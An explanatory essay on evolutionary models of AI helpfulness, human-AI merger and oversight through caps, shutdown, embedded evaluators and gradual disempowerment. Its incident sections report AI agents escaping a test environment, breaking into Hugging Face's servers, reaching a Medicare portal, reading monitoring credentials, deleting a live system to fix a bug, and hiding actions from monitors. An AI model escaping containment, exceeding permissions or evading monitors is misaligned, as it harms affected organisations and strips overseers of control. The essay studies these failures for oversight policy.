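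When AI depends completely on people to recover from shocks, people have some protection even if AI helps them too little. A smaller human population makes fewer repairs, so the next shocks shrink the AI population too. That reduces the harm AI does, so it cannot drive the human population to zero in this version of the model.

When an AI can repair itself, the outcome may depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which a larger human population could do more repairs. In 52 per cent of them, AI became helpful enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. One such run had five shocks in the first generation. Another run had only one, and AI grew so fast that the human population began to decline before helping became common enough. Early AI failures can therefore benefit people in the model by giving them more time.

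Lo and Zhao also tested 400,000 combinations of values, assuming that AI could not repair itself and got no rewards in normal times. The helpful share was high enough in 2.4 per cent of them. This rose to 36.4 per cent with a normal-time reward of 20 per cent, and to 99.7 per cent without rewards but with more favourable ranges for shocks, costs, accuracy and the required share. Nobody has measured these values, and small changes in the chosen ranges can change the results a lot, so the percentages are not probabilities of human survival.

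### How much depends on the assumptions

In most of the model, a lineage has a fixed probability of helping. Its copies don't learn, plan or notice when people are watching. A more capable system might help only when it expected to be evaluated, or try to influence the evaluators. The faking type represents some effects of this behaviour, but not a system that changes its strategy as people change theirs.

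Lo and Zhao also assume that copies act independently, so that 27.5 per cent of them can help while the rest do not. But copies of one model may well do the same thing in the same situation, and the more alike they act, the weaker the insurance argument becomes. If all the copies in the weather example acted alike, the lineage could not insure itself by mixing, and a wholly self-directed lineage would grow more (7.7-fold) than a wholly helpful one (5.2-fold). Helping would then survive only if k were below about 0.02, instead of 0.34.

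The equation for human growth uses population size to measure how well people are doing. Chickens are numerous because people breed them, but we can infer little from this about how well they live, and they have no control over the farm. The human population in the model could likewise grow while people lost all effective control over AI. Conversely, birth rates have fallen in many rich countries where people live longer than ever. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they specified the effects of AI on human growth without deriving them from any account of production or consumption, and that their thresholds are not forecasts.

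Helping may be rewarded even in normal times, since customers pay for AI systems because they are useful. In the model, a large enough reward makes full helpfulness the best policy even if shocks are rare. The version without rewards better describes benefits that nobody buys, such as warnings that reach everyone or the decision to forgo a profitable harm. Paying customers can also reward the wrong behavior, since users sometimes rate misleading answers highly.

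Lo and Zhao disclose that they used ChatGPT and Claude to derive several of the mathematical results and check each other's work, and that they reviewed the final draft themselves. Anyone can check the main formula with a calculator, but only an expert can check the longer proofs.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI remain separate populations. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether the two could instead become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) gives their main precedent as the complex cell, which arose when two independent microbes merged. Rainey and Hochberg suggest that people could similarly become components of an entity that AI coordinates.

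*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) presents three trends as early signs that people and AI are merging into a new evolutionary individual: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people and AI shape each other through feedback, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These trends are weak evidence of a merger. Language has also shaped whom people marry and how they think, and people can hardly manage without it, but they have not merged with it into a new evolutionary individual.

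Stronger evidence would be that human–AI combinations reproduce as combinations. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how this could happen if each child received an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Researchers could then check whether children's AI systems resembled their parents' systems more than those of strangers, and whether differences between families' systems affected how many descendants each family had. Today's assistants would probably fail the first check because a few companies supply much the same models to millions of people and replace them often, so a child could inherit little more than stored data and settings.

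Businesses might make this transition sooner, because they can reproduce without waiting for children to grow up. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, imagines a company that encodes its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. People could copy the system to a new site and recruit staff around it, producing a new company that resembles its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that left the most descendants like themselves. Franchises already copy a business through manuals, so the question is whether AI would make the copies faithful enough for differences to accumulate over many generations.

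Such a process would be bad for oversight. Rainey expects these companies would tend to select and keep employees who complied with the AI's routines and decisions. An employee who often stopped the system to question it could be an excellent overseer and still slow the business's spread.

Rainey also describes a case that would not count as a new individual. AI systems that persist and improve through retraining, without reproducing, could change which people have more children, but selection would still act on humans as long as the human–AI combination did not reproduce. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (Max Planck Society, 2026) makes clear that he is setting out how to recognise a transition, not predicting one. People who are part of a transition could find it hard to recognise. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to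 a collection of articles on the subject, calls such scenarios speculative because people would have to assess a higher level of organisation that may not exist yet.

When parts have merged into a new individual, they have lost much of their independence. Genes in a chromosome no longer replicate separately, and animals usually reproduce through eggs or sperm rather than their other cells. Complex cells formed when two microbes merged. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey points out that the party that starts a merger may not end up in control. People made AI, but they could end up in a role like the mitochondrion's, essential but subordinate.

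Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. But the success of the whole doesn't show that the change would be good for its parts, and people, unlike mitochondria, can object to losing control. A person might be safe and well supplied but unable to correct or replace the AI that coordinated her life.

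People and AI can also work closely together without becoming an individual in this sense. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Hochberg (2026), use "humanbot" for a human and an AI that are tightly coupled but still distinct agents. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even a human–AI combination with some properties of an evolutionary individual would need further organisation to become a single cognitive individual. A radiologist and her software might therefore reason almost as one system without reproducing together, and a business could reproduce along with its AI without having a single mind.

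### Objections to the biological analogy

Many critics think it is a mistake to apply the theory of natural selection to products that people design. *Self-Concern Across Scales* raises the problem that AI agents typically have no heritable mutations, and that even in simulated evolution, designers choose what counts as fitness. Engineers can also look for a harmful trait and remove it on purpose, which natural selection cannot do.

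But selecting for one trait can also produce others that nobody chose. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A company that selects assistants for long subscriptions may similarly end up with flattery unintentionally. Design can also speed up evolution. In announcing *Evolvable AI*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. That should worry people who don't control the process, though it would also let those who do correct mistakes faster than any animal breeder can.

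Another objection, from *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, is that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. But selection doesn't require independent replication. Wheat needs farmers to sow it, and its traits still change depending on which seeds they sow. The objection is more convincing as a claim about replacing people, and it fits Lo and Zhao's finding that a fully dependent AI could not eliminate the humans who repair it.

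AI systems have already taken some steps towards copying themselves unaided. Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. In both, the systems copied only software, and people still had to make the chips and supply the electricity.

It is also unclear what counts as a parent or a generation. A company may train a new model from scratch, using text written by several older models and a method borrowed from a competitor, so the new model has no obvious parent. Lo and Zhao avoid part of this problem by treating a fixed amount of computing power as the individual, but they acknowledge that the upper limit on helpfulness, p/c, depends on how one defines an AI generation. If researchers can't trace how behaviour passes from one AI model to the next, they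 can't test the evolutionary model's predictions about lineages.

Boudry, the critic to whom Müller and colleagues replied, accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. He considers current systems domesticated rather than feral. Müller and colleagues answer that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, people should not wait for certainty before they act. This is a good argument for easy precautions, such as keeping records of where copies run, but a weaker one for burdensome precautions, because it doesn't establish how likely the threat is. The evidence Müller and colleagues give about timing includes the shared "intuition" of a few experts.

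Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that both sides of this dispute think the debate about AI risk focuses too much on when AI will reach human-level intelligence. Viruses do great harm without any intelligence, so the more urgent question may be who controls the copying of AI systems. *Evolvable AI* calls for people to have complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. That is probably no longer possible for models that anyone can already download.

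## Control through limits, shutdown and institutions

Controlling the copying of AI systems is one example of a broader proposal for oversight. People may be unable to approve each action an AI takes, but they could still set its objectives, permissions and budget, and replace it or shut it down.

Suppose a supermarket chain has AI agents that place 40,000 orders a day. No manager can check them all. But managers can tell the agents to keep the shelves full with little waste, restrict them to approved suppliers, and cap their spending. They can also keep last year's software ready to take over, or switch the agents off and have staff order by telephone. If the number of orders doubles, reviewing them takes twice as long, but setting a spending cap takes no longer.

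In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are many forms of control between having a person approve every action and letting an AI act freely. They borrow several of these from older fields, including circuit breakers that automatically cut a system off and the security rule that each program should have only the access its job requires.

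A cap limits how fast a system can do damage, and people's reaction time determines how much damage builds up. If the agents can waste at most C pounds a day, the largest possible loss is

C × (days to detect + days to decide + days to stop)

If the cap is £20,000 a day and the chain takes eight days to notice a fault, one to decide and one to stop it, the chain could lose £200,000. Noticing the fault in three days would halve the possible loss, and so would halving the cap. The formula covers only harm that the cap limits, so it leaves out the risk that one cheap order of contaminated meat kills someone. It also assumes that the agents can't raise the cap or get into another account.

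Good objectives and permissions are harder to write than a budget. Agents told to cut waste could cancel small farms' orders at the last minute if nobody had thought to forbid it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that, when given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Narrower permissions might have prevented this, but someone would have had to foresee that the agent might delete the system to fix a bug.

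### What it takes to stop a system

An off switch helps only if people detect the problem, decide to act, manage to stop the system, and then repair or replace it.

Detecting a problem requires records that the agents can't alter, and someone who can recognise a fault and knows whom to tell. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that most safety testing happens before deployment, with far less monitoring once an organisation is using the system. They also warn that as an agent proves useful, its operators gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. Outsiders can detect some signs of trouble, such as unusual traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, but far fewer when an agent runs on its owner's hardware.

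Someone needs the authority to decide whether to pause the agents. A night manager who sees them buying from an unapproved supplier has to weigh a possible fault against empty shelves in the morning, which her boss will certainly notice. The chain could take that pressure off her by having any breach of permissions trigger an automatic pause that lasts until a director approves a restart, though it would have to accept some needless pauses.

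To stop the agents, the managers have to shut down every copy, withdraw the agents' passwords and hold the orders already placed. The chain also needs another way to order. If the staff who used to order by telephone left three years ago, the managers can still shut the agents down, but the chain may not be able to operate without them.

Before resuming, the chain has to find the cause, fix it and test the repair. A replacement from the same vendor may have the same fault. The people who judge whether the system is ready shouldn't be the ones under pressure to restore it.

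### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best test of these forms of control so far is an incident at OpenAI. The company measures how well its unreleased models can find and exploit security weaknesses, using an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. In July 2026 its agents got out of that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that would help them complete the test. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

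The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team noticed such access, and saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop. |
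| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, and took it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems. |
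| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began containment. |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect activity that began on 8 July, and Hugging Face had gone public three days before OpenAI detected it. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began containment within about a day, much less time than detection had taken.

The decision on 27 June was arguably a worse failure than the late detection. People had an alert, found out which test had caused it, and let the test continue. Containment came 23 days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another at the time. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, those leaders had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

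OpenAI also resumed too early. Between 5 and 7 July it closed the route the agents had used, but by 8 July they had found another. Its staff had fixed a weakness in the network without finding out why the agents kept looking for weaknesses. Training may partly explain this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later found that models had sometimes earned rewards after getting round their restrictions. Such rewards can reinforce the habit, so a company that uses rewards to set an objective has less control over it than it thinks.

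Axios also reports that the agents got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If the agents can get into that tool, they may be able to stop it from sending later alerts.

In OpenAI's defence, it had switched off safeguards on purpose to measure what the models could do, and it says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity. Even if that is true, internal tests are a poor place to have the weakest monitoring, because they are where a company runs the models it understands least.

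Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, studied the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

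In June, agents had also gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that companies admitted after the Hugging Face breach. The public therefore learned of it weeks after it happened, at best. The date of an admission doesn't show when anyone first noticed the access or what they stopped as a result, so this case is weaker evidence about response times than the Hugging Face breach.

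The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested this claim.

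### What the companies stopped

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its training by 18 August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that for two weeks it paused the training of models meant for deployment, and that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also hacked real systems during tests, stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

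In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

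This was a better restart than the one in July, because OpenAI looked for weaknesses beyond the one it already knew about. But the evidence that the repairs work comes from OpenAI. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

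OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

These decisions show that in 2026 the developers could still stop their own systems, and sometimes did so despite serious drawbacks. None of these decisions involved withdrawing a product that customers already relied on. Shelving an unreleased model disappoints people, but switching off one that runs hospitals' records or a supermarket's orders would leave its users without a service.

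### Why competition makes stopping expensive

A company that pauses bears most of the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit of a safer industry. Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to pause. Each pause is worth 4 to both companies because it reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both. The company that pauses loses time worth 3. If only one pauses, customers worth another 4 move to its rival. The table shows the result for one of the companies.

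| | Rival pauses | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 5 | −3 |
| Company carries on | 8 | 0 |

Both rivals would prefer a joint pause, worth 5 to each, to no pause at all. But each does better by 3 if it carries on, whatever the other does, so neither pauses. Competition for customers causes this. If customers never switched, each would do better by 1 if it paused, whether or not the other paused. A penalty of more than 3 for carrying on would also make pausing the better choice, which is the usual argument for a binding rule.

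Anthropic's safety policy changed in the way this example would lead us to expect. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). This exception weakens the commitment most when competitors are close.

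The companies did pause parts of their work that summer, so the numbers in the table can't fully explain their behavior. An incident can also make it riskier to continue. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by late August, and a second break-in during an investigation would have looked much worse than the first. But this pressure comes after something has gone wrong in public, and a company planning to sell shares at a very high valuation has reasons to keep the pause short.

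In September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for the industry to slow down together. The first step he proposed was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company and can look at models before release, training data and internal safety tests. They could notice problems that the company's staff have missed, or tell the public about ones the company would rather keep quiet. A continuing presence also makes sense because risks appear between inspections. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment period ended on 16 March, about seven weeks before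 the first warning signs in OpenAI's account.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after Amodei's essay. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company, and to take no payment that depends on what they find. They also want several evaluator organisations at each company, free to disagree in public.

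Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and does not seek to approve the full text.

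Anthropic has since begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to |
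| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots. An outsider would probably learn about a decision like the one of 27 June faster from an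 employee's message than from a safety document.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors have kept some independence. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team may publicly describe the conditions and limits it worked under, so readers can at least judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but thinks the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge.

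Employees also have to feel free to speak. Before the announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including its technical contact for the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now hesitate to raise concerns with an assessor.

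Few of the commitments made in 2026 bind anyone:

| Commitment | Binding? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on pausing | No. The company wrote it and has already changed it. |
| Calls to pace development | No. They set no date, limit or penalty. |
| Pledges of employee-like access | No. Each company decides what the words mean. |
| White House Accord on internal controls and outside evaluators, signed in September | No. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. |
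| Contracts with evaluators | Yes, between the company and the evaluator. |

The contracts between AI companies and evaluators bind both sides, but some of their clearest terms restrict the evaluators. Reuters saw one contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it does not cover training runs.

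None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to stop a training run. Embedded evaluators therefore improve the detection of problems, but the company still decides whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A stronger arrangement would specify which findings trigger a pause and let someone outside the company confirm that it is safe to resume.

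### The gradual disempowerment argument

All these controls belong to institutions: companies, regulators, courts and governments. The controls protect people only as long as the institutions have reason to use them on people's behalf. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove that reason, and that people could permanently lose influence over society without any AI seizing power. Their argument has four steps:

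1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. People who lose influence in one sphere are less able to correct what goes wrong in the others.
4. The losses can therefore build up until people can no longer reverse them.

A port with 1,000 dockers has to listen to them, because no ship gets unloaded if they strike. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. Rulers also need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order to act against their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments that live on oil revenue, and need little tax from their citizens, often respond less to the public. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. That suggests people can keep their influence if they secure it early.

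For the second step, suppose the port automates and keeps 50 technicians. The other 950 workers could no longer shut it down by striking. This could happen without anyone wishing them harm, if the owners automated because rival ports had done so and customers wanted cheaper shipping. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection similarly stops favouring helpful AI once AI needs few enough repairs from people.

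The third step explains why the usual remedies might not work. Dockers who lose their jobs can normally vote for a government that taxes the port and supports them. But if that government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it has a reason to put those companies first. If voters also get their news and advice from the companies' systems, they may not hear the strongest case for a tax, or think of one. Each sphere used to check the others, and all of them weaken together.

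The fourth step is the most speculative, because it requires that people fail to act while they still have enough influence and that no later change restores it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone doesn't meet that standard, since people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't prove that control is already inadequate. For example, the supermarket's agents may become twice as capable while the managers' safeguards remain more than adequate.

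### What critics say

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of AI that the second step relies on. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use it. They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. They expect human work to change rather than disappear, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, when people lifted less and operated machines more. A growing share of jobs would consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, so people would still be needed and would keep their bargaining power.

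They also argue that a poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes to be good business, so companies have their own reasons to keep people in charge. The events of 2026 give this some support. After a break-in by its own agents, OpenAI lost weeks of training and a good deal of public trust, and received a subpoena.

The commercial incentive works best for failures that are sudden, visible and traceable to a company. Dockers' slow loss of influence is none of these, and the port's accounts may improve every year while it happens. Moving into control work also preserves dockers' leverage only if it employs enough of them. If only 20 out of 1,000 become supervisors of machines, those 20 have a great deal of leverage and the other 980 have none. In programming, people have moved from writing code to supervising, but human review has not kept up with output, and software now does much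 of the checking. AI could end up doing control work more cheaply than people too.

Another reply is that usefulness isn't the only reason people have rights. Pensioners and children produce little, yet rich countries spend heavily on both. This is a fair objection to the first step if need is taken to be the only reason, but Kulveit and colleagues say only that it is part of the reason. Pensioners also vote, own property and have relatives who work, so their position doesn't show what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed.

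People might also keep their influence by owning the AI. A citizen whose pension fund holds shares in the port gains when it automates, and a government could tax the profits and distribute them. This would replace much of the lost income. But ownership depends on courts and governments continuing to protect it, and the third step gives reason to doubt that they will. Also, a small number of people currently own most of the shares.

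Finally, if AI systems do what their users want, people could ask them how to avoid disempowerment. That might help a great deal. An honest AI adviser could tell a government early on which powers it was about to lose. But it would still correctly advise the port's owners to automate, because their rivals are automating. Good advice to each party doesn't solve a problem caused by everyone acting sensibly alone. The port's owners and their rivals would need an enforceable agreement, as the two AI companies would.

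The disagreement therefore depends largely on timing. If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, voters will have time to notice the change and many elections in which to respond. Countries have adapted to upheavals as large as industrialisation. If it spreads in a few years, the people who lose their jobs may lose their political leverage before new institutions are ready. The pauses of 2026 can't settle this, because they tested only whether companies could stop systems that society did not yet depend on.
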